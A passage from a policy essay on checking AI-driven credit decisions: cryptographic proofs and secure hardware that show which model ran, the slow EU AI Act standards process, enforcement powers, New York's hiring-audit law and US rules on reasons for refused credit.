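### Proving which model is running

An audit covers the model that the auditor saw. A supplier could show her a careful model and then run a cheaper one for the bank. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) discusses the same problem with an insurance company that passes an audit and wants to keep its model private. Cryptography offers a solution in four steps:

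1. The supplier puts the model's numbers and a secret random value through a function that returns a short code, called a commitment, and publishes the code.
2. The auditor tests the model and confirms that it matches the code.
3. For each later decision, the supplier computes a proof that the committed model turns this input into this output.
4. The bank, the applicant or an inspector checks the proof without seeing the model.

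The commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can learn anything about the model from the code, and binding, so that the supplier cannot find a different model that fits the same code. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The supplier should publish its commitment before it sees the auditor's test cases, because otherwise it can build a model to pass them.

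A checker can verify a computation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the supplier reports that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes three million. If she uses remainders after division by a prime near two billion, her chance of accepting a wrong C is at most about one in two billion. Real proof systems combine many random checks and require the supplier to fix its intermediate results before it learns the random numbers. Zero-knowledge systems also mask the values the checker sees.

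Such a proof would prevent a developer from passing off the response to one input as the response to another. It would therefore solve the manipulation task in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, where auditors who saw only outputs could do no better than guess.

### What proofs cost

Proving has been far slower than inference. In tests reported in *zkComposer* (2026), an earlier system, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that a small language model had generated in under a tenth of a second. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that another system, zkLLM, took about 250 to 340 times as long as plain inference for a 7-billion-parameter model. In June 2026, a survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), still described proofs for language models as early-stage infrastructure.

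By November the costs had fallen considerably. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. Across the models Solberg tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. If each recommendation ran to 4,096 tokens, a bank that refused 10,000 people a year could prove them all for about 640 dollars, though the proofs would fill about 1.4 terabytes.

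Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that they would reveal a secret model after about 20,000 uses, so Sable suits models whose parameters are already public. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the model. It works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, and handles about 111 tokens per second on one processor. By default, FlashProve proves only one token of a reply, and it doesn't detect whether the supplier has cut the reply short. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices between words, so a supplier can't rerun the assistant until it gets the refusal it wants. FlashProve also limits how many batches of proofs one commitment can support. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design whose secrecy does not depend on such a limit.

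These proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic. Language models normally run on rounded decimals, whose results can vary slightly between machines, so suppliers have to convert the model first. In Solberg's 32-billion-parameter example, the converted model's preferred next token matched the original's at 86.3 percent of positions. For two other models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed within two percentage points of the originals' scores. An auditor should test the converted version, because the proofs apply to that version.

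### Secure hardware

Some processors can provide evidence of which software they run. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the chip isolates the model from the rest of the machine, measures the software at launch and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An inspector compares the signed measurement with that of the audited version.

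This adds far less computing overhead than a proof. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a throughput loss of 4 to 8 percent on Nvidia's H100 processors. The model also doesn't have to be converted to whole numbers.

With secure hardware, the inspector has to trust the chip and its manufacturer, whereas a proof depends only on cryptographic assumptions. The audited company may also own the machine and could tamper with it. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from secure processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory, and anyone with such a key can sign false measurements. Secure hardware is still probably the more practical choice today for routine checks of a large language model, and an authority could ask for a full proof of a few decisions picked at random.

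### What a proof leaves open

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes the audit of a lender that must prove its credit scores come from the approved model. After accepting the proof, the auditor still has to check where the input data came from and whether the property proved is the one the regulator requires.

For the applicant who scored 560, a proof would show that the committed model produced that score from the file it received. It would not show whether the file overstated her debts or whether the model marked her down for her neighbourhood. For the assistant's reasoning text, a proof, like a log, shows that the model generated the text, but not that the text is complete.

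A supplier can also prove some properties that matter to applicants. The letter might say that the model would have approved her with 5,000 euros less debt. The supplier could prove that one committed model refuses her file and approves the same file with the lower debt. She, or a consumer group acting for her, could check this proof without any access to the model. Outsiders could then verify the reversal test in clause (c) for every letter, although the test would still miss any reasons that the letter left out. A property has to be specified in terms of the model's inputs and outputs before anyone can prove it this way, so the method cannot prove that the bank had good reasons.

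## Whether standards bodies can write such requirements

An inspector with the right access can already test whether a stated change reverses a refusal, or whether an archived model reproduces a logged score. But as of late October 2026, no standard cited under the AI Act required a supplier to pass either test. One possible explanation is premise 4 of the sceptical argument, that standards bodies cannot supply what science lacks.

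A committee can also fail for reasons that more research would not fix. Its members may be unable to agree on an existing test. Outsiders may object that a private committee has no right to decide how many applicants may receive a wrong reason.

### Writing a standard before the science is settled

Standards bodies have often worked on subjects that researchers did not fully understand. When NIST wanted a new encryption standard in 1997, nobody could prove that any practical cipher was secure, so it held a public contest. Cryptographers submitted 15 designs and spent about two years attacking them, and in 2000 NIST chose one called Rijndael. ISO and IEC later included it in a standard of their own.

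A contest needs an agreed test for failure, such as somebody breaking a cipher. For methods that explain scoring models, the organisers could build models with known rules and count how often the changes that each method says would reverse a decision actually do so. For a language model's reasoning text, they could only count how many of their own planted hints each method revealed, so a method could win and still miss every other influence on the model's answer.

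Governments have also paid for the measurement research. Around 2000, European regulators wanted to limit the fine particles in diesel exhaust, but the usual method, weighing the soot on a filter, could hardly distinguish between the cleanest cars. Counting the particles was more sensitive, but the count depended on how a laboratory cooled and diluted the exhaust, because vapours condense into new droplets. A UN working group settled on heating the sample to remove the droplets and counting only solid particles larger than about 23 nanometres. It then sent the same car to several laboratories to see whether their counts agreed. An EU limit based on this method applied to new diesel models from 2011. The cut-off excludes smaller particles that may also be harmful, but manufacturers and regulators now count the same kind of particles.

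Fuel engineers fixed by convention how to measure a petrol's octane number. They compare how the petrol knocks in a specified test engine with how blends of two reference chemicals knock. Two versions of the test, run under different conditions, give different numbers for the same petrol, and neither is the true one. European pumps show one of them and American pumps show the average. The convention is useful because engineers compared it with real driving, and revised it after road tests in 1932 showed that the laboratory method ranked some fuels wrongly. A committee that fixed one way of calculating Shapley values would need a similar check, such as following applicants who acted on their letters and counting how many then got the loan.

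All of this took money, staff and equipment. JTC 21 has no laboratory, and most of its experts depend on their employers to pay for their time. Article 15 of the AI Act requires the Commission to encourage methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't cover explanations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has proposed a benchmarking institute for AI that could do some of this work.

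Premise 4 is therefore roughly true of a committee working alone, but not of one backed by a research programme. It still holds for the internal workings of large language models, because the organisers of a contest would not know the right answers either.

### The record of JTC 21

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| June 2024 | Parliament and the Council sign the AI Act |
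| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission amends its request and extends the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures to speed up drafting |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286, on quality management |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 |

The Commission sent its request more than a year before the Act was final, so JTC 21 began drafting for a law whose wording could still change. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, Commission officials were still objecting to the structure and scope of the drafts. The committee is also large. More than 160 people attended its May 2025 meeting in Stavanger, where the Commission pressed for timely delivery, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness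 Newsletter 9* (2025).

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for information and final comments. The boards also decided that when a draft skips the formal vote, JTC 21 will address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

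That last decision could greatly affect requirements for explanations. If a consumer group points out during the enquiry that a clause on explainable outputs has no test, but the national bodies approve the draft anyway, CEN and CENELEC can publish the clause unchanged and consider the objection later. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard, but that would cause further delay, which it has been trying to avoid.

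The boards wanted the standards by the end of 2026. JTC 21 finished its draft on risk management, prEN 18228, in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). In October 2026, the European Parliament's research service counted one published harmonised standard and described the rest as still under development. The European logging standard is expected in mid-2027, after the boards' target date.

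The logging standard is a useful test of premise 4. Software engineers have kept logs for decades, and specifying a timestamp requires no new science. If a lack of science were the main cause of delay, this standard should have come early. Its lateness suggests that the procedure is slow even when the knowledge exists. EN 18286, which came first, is a less informative test because a standard on company procedures both needs little new science and is easier to agree on.

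### How missing standards moved the law

The high-risk rules were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of changes to its digital laws, and the part on AI became the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the Regulation is dated 8 July. (The timeline from Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which conflicts with the Regulation.) The Regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

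The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to the late standards, the absence of common specifications and other guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities. They said that applying the rules on schedule would have raised costs too much. Finishing the standards in 2025 might therefore not have prevented the delay.

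The Commission first proposed that the rules start a set period after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. Under that proposal, a company that wanted more time would have gained from slow drafting, at least until those dates. Legislators removed this incentive by choosing fixed dates. Several dozen European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. No public evidence shows that anyone on JTC 21 stalled deliberately, although outsiders cannot read the minutes to check.

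Because the dates are fixed, the supplier of the loan model must meet Article 13 in December 2027 even if no transparency standard exists. Without one, it has to make its own case that it complies. A missing standard could also force some makers of regulated products to hire an outside assessor. Product law lets them avoid this by following harmonised standards, but for a high-risk AI system they can do so only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the Act's requirements for it.

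The Regulation also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. According to its recitals, these should build on the harmonised standards already cited for the AI Act, of which there is one so far.

### What consensus does to a clause

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but a few determined members can hold up a clause for a long time.

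Suppose a committee wants to set a pass mark for the reversal test in clause (c), and five suppliers have tried the test on their own models. The change stated in their refusal letters reverses the decision in 97, 94, 88, 80 and 60 percent of cases. If each supplier opposes any pass mark it would fail, the highest mark with no opposition is 60 percent. A two-thirds majority could agree on 80 percent, but only one supplier would support 95 percent.

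The same five would probably all accept "The provider shall document its explanation method", since each can comply at a similar cost. A definition is even easier to agree on, because it can be broad enough for everyone to keep their own meaning. The definition of explainability in TS 6254, which covers both rationales and justifications, looks like such a compromise. That is only a guess, since ISO/IEC's stated reason was that readers have varied needs.

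The example is too pessimistic in some ways. Consumer groups and public authorities also take part, and national bodies cast the votes, not suppliers. A national body with no large AI companies at home might vote for a 95 percent pass mark. Committees also regularly set numerical limits when the harm is obvious. Toy standards use a small cylinder to identify parts that a young child could choke on, and a manufacturer whose parts fit inside it cannot easily argue for a smaller cylinder. The harm from a wrong explanation is much less obvious, so a supplier that opposes a high pass mark can always say, often correctly, that the figure is arbitrary.

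A committee can avoid the argument by requiring suppliers only to declare their reversal rate, measured in a specified way. Even the supplier at 60 percent can comply, so it has less reason to object, though it may dislike the publicity. Banks could refuse to buy from the suppliers with the worst rates, and legislators would get the data they need to set a minimum later. Requiring a declared figure is weaker than setting a pass mark, but it is probably the strongest requirement on explanations that a consensus committee could adopt soon.

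### Who takes part, and who can find out

A standards committee may be able to agree on a requirement but lack the authority to impose it. Two judgments have led people to ask whether standards bodies, which once attracted little attention, have that authority.

In *James Elliott Construction*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it. An Irish builder had sued a supplier after crushed stone swelled under a Dublin youth centre and damaged the building, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard for such stone. The Court said it could, and pointed to the Commission's detailed monitoring of the drafting process. In *Public.Resource.Org*, two non-profits asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toys, and the Commission refused because of copyright.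 The Court held in 2024 that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed that objection.

Corporate Europe Observatory based its complaint on these rulings. If standards are law, it argued, citizens should be able to see who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. The rules for the Commission's own expert groups already contain similar duties.

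The European Commission's position changed during the dispute. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle of standardisation but denied responsibility for what the standards organisations produce or how they produce it. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry in September 2025, described this denial as hard to reconcile with recent case law. By February 2026 the Commission accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after drafting, though it maintained that the technical content was not its business.

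It still opposed most of the demands. It argued that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards, and that rules against conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that make AI systems and much of the expertise. The second argument is a good reason not to bar those companies, but they could still be named. Readers who know that a supplier's employee drafted a clause can take that into account when they judge it.

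On industry dominance, the Commission relied on the questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Even if that share is accurate, it is a poor measure of influence. A company can pay several engineers to draft full-time, while a charity's only expert may have to cover several working groups. The EU gives the trade union confederation about 366,000 euros a year and the consumer group ANEC about 1.37 million, but those sums cover all their standards work, not just AI. A majority of the experts also cannot outvote the national bodies.

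Secrecy also makes it harder to learn why a requirement is missing. The code of conduct at CEN and CENELEC forbids participants to reveal who said what outside the official minutes without consent, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reminded readers that all ongoing projects are confidential. If a transparency standard appears without a test, an outsider won't know whether the committee looked for one and found nothing, which would call for research, or a few members blocked a test that worked, which would call for a change of procedure.

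The judgments do not settle whether drafts and minutes must be public. The Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, according to the European Ombudsman's letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Ombudsman's inquiry ended on 25 November with *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged it to push the standards bodies to be more open and suggested how.

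The Ombudsman's decision clears the Commission but not JTC 21, because CEN and CENELEC, which run the committee, are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's remit. It will remain unclear whether large companies dominate the drafting as long as the drafters' affiliations are secret.

### How much explanation is enough

Some questions would remain unsuitable for a standards committee even with better representation. The European Ombudsman observed that the AI request leaves CEN and CENELEC with "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumers' organisation BEUC asks for laws specific enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation, and for a check that each new proposal of this kind does not delegate lawmaking to them.

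A clause on loan refusal letters involves both technical and political decisions. The technical ones include how to edit an applicant's file without describing a person who could not exist, and how many letters an inspector must sample. The political ones include whether a letter should help the applicant get a loan next time or help her prove discrimination, which is a question about her rights. They also include what share of applicants may receive a wrong reason, and when a supplier's trade secrets outweigh an applicant's interest in knowing the true reason.

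Standards committees have always made some value judgments, and they would have almost nothing to write if they refused to. The size of the cylinder in the toy standard reflects a judgment about how much inconvenience to impose on manufacturers to save some children, and few people want a parliament to debate it. Legislators are also slow, and they often leave a phrase vague because they could not agree on anything clearer.

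But parents and toy makers broadly agree on what the cylinder is for, whereas applicants and banks disagree about the purpose of an explanation. Legislators or the Commission should therefore decide the purpose and the acceptable error rate in public, and committees should write the method. The Court of Justice has already settled part of this for fully automated credit decisions, since *Dun & Bradstreet* requires the company to explain the principles it actually applied. A committee that wrote a test for that would be working out the details of the Court's decision.

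### Other ways to write the rules

| Route | Who decides the text | Legal effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | National standards bodies, by vote | Presumption of conformity once cited |
| Common specifications | The Commission, with a committee of member states | Presumption of conformity |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, after consultation | No presumption, but providers can rely on it to show compliance |
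| NIST draft | NIST staff, after public comments | None by itself |

Common specifications would fit this division of labour best, because the Commission answers to Parliament and can set a threshold without consensus among suppliers. Article 41 of the Act allows them when, among other things, standards are late or do not adequately address fundamental rights. The missed deadlines of 2025 arguably met the first condition. Common specifications also put more pressure on companies than a harmonised standard does, because a provider that departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

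The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends common specifications for concerns about safety and fundamental rights that harmonised standards do not capture. The specifications for HIV and SARS-CoV-2 tests are an encouraging example, but *Harmonising AI* (2021), by the British consultancy OXIL, described the results in fields such as medical devices as mixed. The European Commission would also face the same gaps in knowledge as JTC 21, with fewer engineers. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it might fill the gaps with guidance instead, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance is quicker, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

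Codes of practice are faster to write than standards. Independent experts wrote the one for general-purpose models between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants, while JTC 21 took more than three years to get one standard cited. The code was faster partly because it left hard questions open, such as how much access for outside evaluators is "appropriate". It also has less legal weight. In the 2026 Regulation, the European Parliament and Council described such codes as having "limited legal effect" and removed the Commission's power to approve them through implementing acts.

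NIST has tried to speed up the early stages of standards writing. In 2025 it began a pilot project on "zero drafts", preliminary texts that its staff write with public input and then offer to standards bodies. One of the first topics was how to document models and data sets. A zero draft can save a committee months of work on a first outline, and it could include a worked-out test for explanations, with trial results. The committee would still have to agree on the test, so a zero draft helps more when a committee lacks knowledge than when its members disagree.

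### International standards for advanced AI

In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Peter Cihon made an early case that international standards could spread good safety practice between companies and countries. He argued that trade rules and customers' demands would give the standards force, and he urged AI researchers to join the standards committees, which lacked their expertise. Industry associations such as DigitalEurope also favour international standards, mainly because companies that sell in many countries would rather comply with one set of requirements. Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi question whether the formal standards bodies can write useful safety standards for the most advanced models while the science is immature and the models change so quickly.

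Events since 2019 support those who doubt that standards bodies can write enforceable requirements for explainability. SC 42 has produced a vocabulary, a taxonomy of transparency and a catalogue of explanation methods, but no requirement that a system could fail for giving false explanations. For scoring models, the cause is a lack of will or procedural problems more than gaps in the science, so Cihon could still be right about them. A committee would need several years to standardise a test for large language models, but researchers have seen their tests lose value within a year or two.

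European and international standards have also begun to diverge. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act and got a separate European one, so a supplier that sells worldwide may now need both. BEUC wants the Commission to be able to require that a standard be drafted only in Europe, arguing that harmonised standards are part of EU law, which companies from other countries should not write. Logging is more hopeful because the European draft builds on the international one.

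The United States and China each disagree with Europe about what standards are for. The US prefers voluntary standards led by companies. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards on facial recognition and surveillance. China's government plans standards centrally. In 2024 it set a target of creating more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026 and helping to develop at least 20 international ones. It can also make a national standard compulsory, as it did in 2025 for the labelling of AI-generated content. An inspector can easily check for such a label, but the label doesn't explain an AI system's decisions.

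A worldwide pass mark for explanations is therefore very unlikely. In SC 42, a country that wants voluntary guidance can vote against a threshold that another country would turn into law. A shared test method is more realistic. For cars, countries agreed through the UN on a common laboratory driving cycle for measuring emissions, and the EU and Japan apply their own limits to the results, although Japan left out the fastest part of the cycle and the United States kept its own test. SC 42 could likewise specify how to run a reversal test on a credit model. The EU could then set a minimum rate, while other countries required suppliers only to publish their rates.

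## Who would enforce the requirements, and what enforcement has achieved

ISO, the IEC and the IEEE do not police compliance with their standards. ISO issues no certificates. The IEC and the IEEE run certification schemes, but only for organisations that apply, and none of the three can make a company hand over its model or fine the company. If a bank says its refusal letters follow TS 6254 but the explanations in them are meaningless, nobody at SC 42 is responsible for checking.

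Several other kinds of organisation do this work:

- *Accreditation bodies*, such as UKAS in Britain and DAkkS in Germany, check that certifiers are competent and impartial. They also evaluate each other.
- *Certifiers*, mostly private firms, check a company against a standard for a fee. They can suspend or withdraw its certificate.
- *Notified bodies* are assessors that an EU state has designated to check products under a particular EU law.
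- *Market surveillance authorities* are public agencies that check products already in use and can order them off the market.
- *Courts* decide claims by people who have suffered harm, and appeals by companies that an authority has punished.
- *Customers* can refuse to buy, or sue a supplier that breaks a contract.

The harshest penalty a certifier can impose is withdrawing its certificate, which has little effect on a company that never sought one. Only a public authority or a court can act against a company that has not agreed to be checked.

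### Who assesses a high-risk system

Under the AI Act, the supplier of the loan model checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the model before the bank starts using it.

| System | Who assesses it first |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, exam marking and most other listed uses | The provider |
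| Biometric identification and emotion recognition | The provider, if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law names, often a notified body |

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the Act's duties for high-risk systems as mostly self-regulatory. It contrasts them with the Digital Services Act, which since 2024 has required yearly outside audits of online platforms with more than 45 million users.

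Self-assessment is normal in EU product law, and makers of most toys and household electronics also assess their own products. Having notified bodies assess every credit model, and reassess it after every substantial change, would require far more qualified assessors than exist. The weakness of self-assessment is that the supplier decides whether its own system is "sufficiently transparent" under Article 13. But a notified body would have much the same problem, because no cited standard gives either of them a test for sufficient transparency.

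### What an authority can demand

Outside scrutiny of the loan model therefore begins after the bank starts using it. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. For the bank, this is normally the agency that already supervises its finances. The supplier may answer to a different authority, so one refused loan could involve both authorities.

The authority can demand the technical documentation, the logs and the data that the supplier used to train and test the model, and it can ask for remote access to those data. It can also inspect premises unannounced and obtain samples of a product under a cover identity. To get source code, it must show that it needs the code to assess conformity and that tests based on the data and documentation have not been enough. A notified body must meet similar conditions before it can see a model's parameters.

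These powers would let the authority run the reversal test, provided it could query the archived model. The Act does not require the authority to run such a test, or set a reversal rate below which the supplier has broken the law.

The maximum fines depend on the breach:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using AI for a prohibited purpose | 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
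| Breaking the main duties of providers and deployers | 15 million euros or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | 7.5 million euros or 1% |

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower one to small firms. A supplier with a turnover of 10 million euros can therefore be fined at most 300,000 euros for breaching its main duties.

The Act's list of duties that carry these fines does not include the applicant's right to an explanation under Article 86, so each member state sets its own penalty for violating that right. A bank that does not tell applicants it used a high-risk system could be fined up to 15 million euros, because that duty is on the list, but a bank that tells them and then explains the decision badly faces whatever penalty its country has set.

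Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were late. The rules on designating notified bodies have also applied since that date, according to the European Parliament's timeline. A shortage of notified bodies could delay makers of biometric systems, but it would not affect the loan model, whose supplier doesn't need one. Authorities matter more for credit, because they are the only public check on the supplier's declaration.

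### New York's bias audits

The EU's high-risk rules haven't taken effect yet, so evidence about enforcement has to come from elsewhere. New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check the tool every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor reports how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, and divides each group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often. The law doesn't require employers to explain individual decisions, so it should be easier to enforce than one that does.

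For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 for audit reports and notices to candidates. They searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

A year later, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) reported similar results in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report had found that more than 98 percent of these companies use software to track applicants. Such software doesn't always make or shape decisions, so many of the other companies may have had no duty to publish anything.

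When an audit is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore escape the law by saying that its recruiters give more weight to interviews, even if another employer using the same software is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

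Employers also had good reasons not to publish. The law sets no minimum ratio, but regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and a company that posts one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. The fine for posting nothing is at most 1,500 dollars a day, or 547,500 dollars a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. People in the audit industry thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports did, so the published audits probably overrepresent tools that scored well.

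Even an honest audit can miss a disparity when demographic data are missing. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. Another 50 applicants don't state their sex, and 10 of them advance. If all 50 are women, the women's rate is 52 out of 150 and the ratio is 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

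For tools that score candidates, the audit counts the people in each group who score above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5 percent could pass this test with a tool that hardly ever puts women in the top 5 percent. Two auditors would get the same number, but it would not show who gets interviewed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also left the auditor, or some standards body, to decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect.

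### What the city's inspectors missed

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

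The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but rejected candidates seldom know that software played a part. Those who did know might not have got through. When the state's auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The department had also failed to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

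The law lets employers judge whether it applies to them, and the agency in charge barely checked compliance, so the law's results don't show that mandatory audits can't work. A legislator could fix both problems by requiring every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such tool. A false statement would then be an offence that an inspector could prove. Inconsistent review is a harder problem for explanation requirements. One official review found 1 problem, while another found 17 in the same documents. Even a precise test written by a committee will achieve little if inspectors do not run it.

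### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. This is the nearest thing to a duty of explanation with a long record. The reasons must be faithful, meaning they must describe the factors the lender actually used. The bank's letter about its old 40 percent rule would be illegal if the model had not used that rule.

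Several agencies enforce the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises the largest banks and many other lenders, and its examiners can ask for internal documents and models without waiting for a complaint. Applicants can also sue, but they would first need some sign that their letter was false.

For decades, lenders mostly explained refusals by picking reasons, such as an unsatisfactory record of paying on time, from a checklist on the government's sample forms. Complex models made this practice harder to defend. In a circular on AI, the CFPB (2023) told lenders they could not rely on the checklist if its reasons did not "specifically and accurately" indicate why they had refused the applicant. The law firm Skadden (2024) objected that this was a higher standard than the sample forms had required.

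The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) gives the best public account of how examiners check the reasons. Examiners visited car-loan companies whose models sometimes used more than a thousand variables. They found that the lenders had not validated their methods of choosing the reasons, and so could not show that the letters were accurate. The CFPB told them to test and validate these methods. The lenders changed their procedures and sent in reports, which the examiners were still reviewing.

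The examiners checked whether the lenders had validated the reasons stated in their letters. The account does not mention examiners rerunning refused applications to see whether those reasons held, or any error rate that a lender had to meet. It leaves the choice of validation method to the lender, so two lenders could validate the same letters by different methods and reach opposite conclusions, as the two ways of filling in missing inputs for Shapley values show.

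The CFPB had the skill to go further. In the same round of work, its examiners studied credit card lenders whose models produced worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. They used open-source software to look for alternative models and, in most cases, found ones that appeared to reduce the disparities while predicting about as well. A team that can do this can certainly change one input and rerun a model. But there was no agreed measure for testing the reasons, comparable to the difference in outcomes between groups used to test for discrimination.

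### How the American rules stand in 2026

The duty to give accurate reasons is still law, but federal enforcement has weakened. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its circulars on AI and refusal letters. The Bureau did not dispute their content in the withdrawal notice, according to a summary of *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025). *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from America's Credit Unions, reports that the Bureau decided it should no longer enforce or rely on them. The CFPB (2025) reported that during the year it had closed numerous investigations, ended or changed more than twenty final orders and dropped nearly twenty lawsuits. Those figures cover all its work, and refusal letters were at most a small part of it.

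The position in 2026 is less clear. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column in a mortgage trade magazine, reports that the CFPB issued a new circular on 5 May, telling lenders that complex models do not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. If so, the Bureau has restored much of what it withdrew. But the column's description closely matches a circular from 2022, so Liput may have confused the two.

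According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), Regulation B has stated since 21 July 2026 that the Act does not cover "disparate impact", meaning neutral practices that harm a protected group. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the new rule in court. Under this rule, the loan model might mark down a mostly Black neighbourhood without the bank intending to discriminate. The bank must still name the neighbourhood if it was a main reason for a refusal, but the applicant could do less with that information, and examiners have less reason to look for it.

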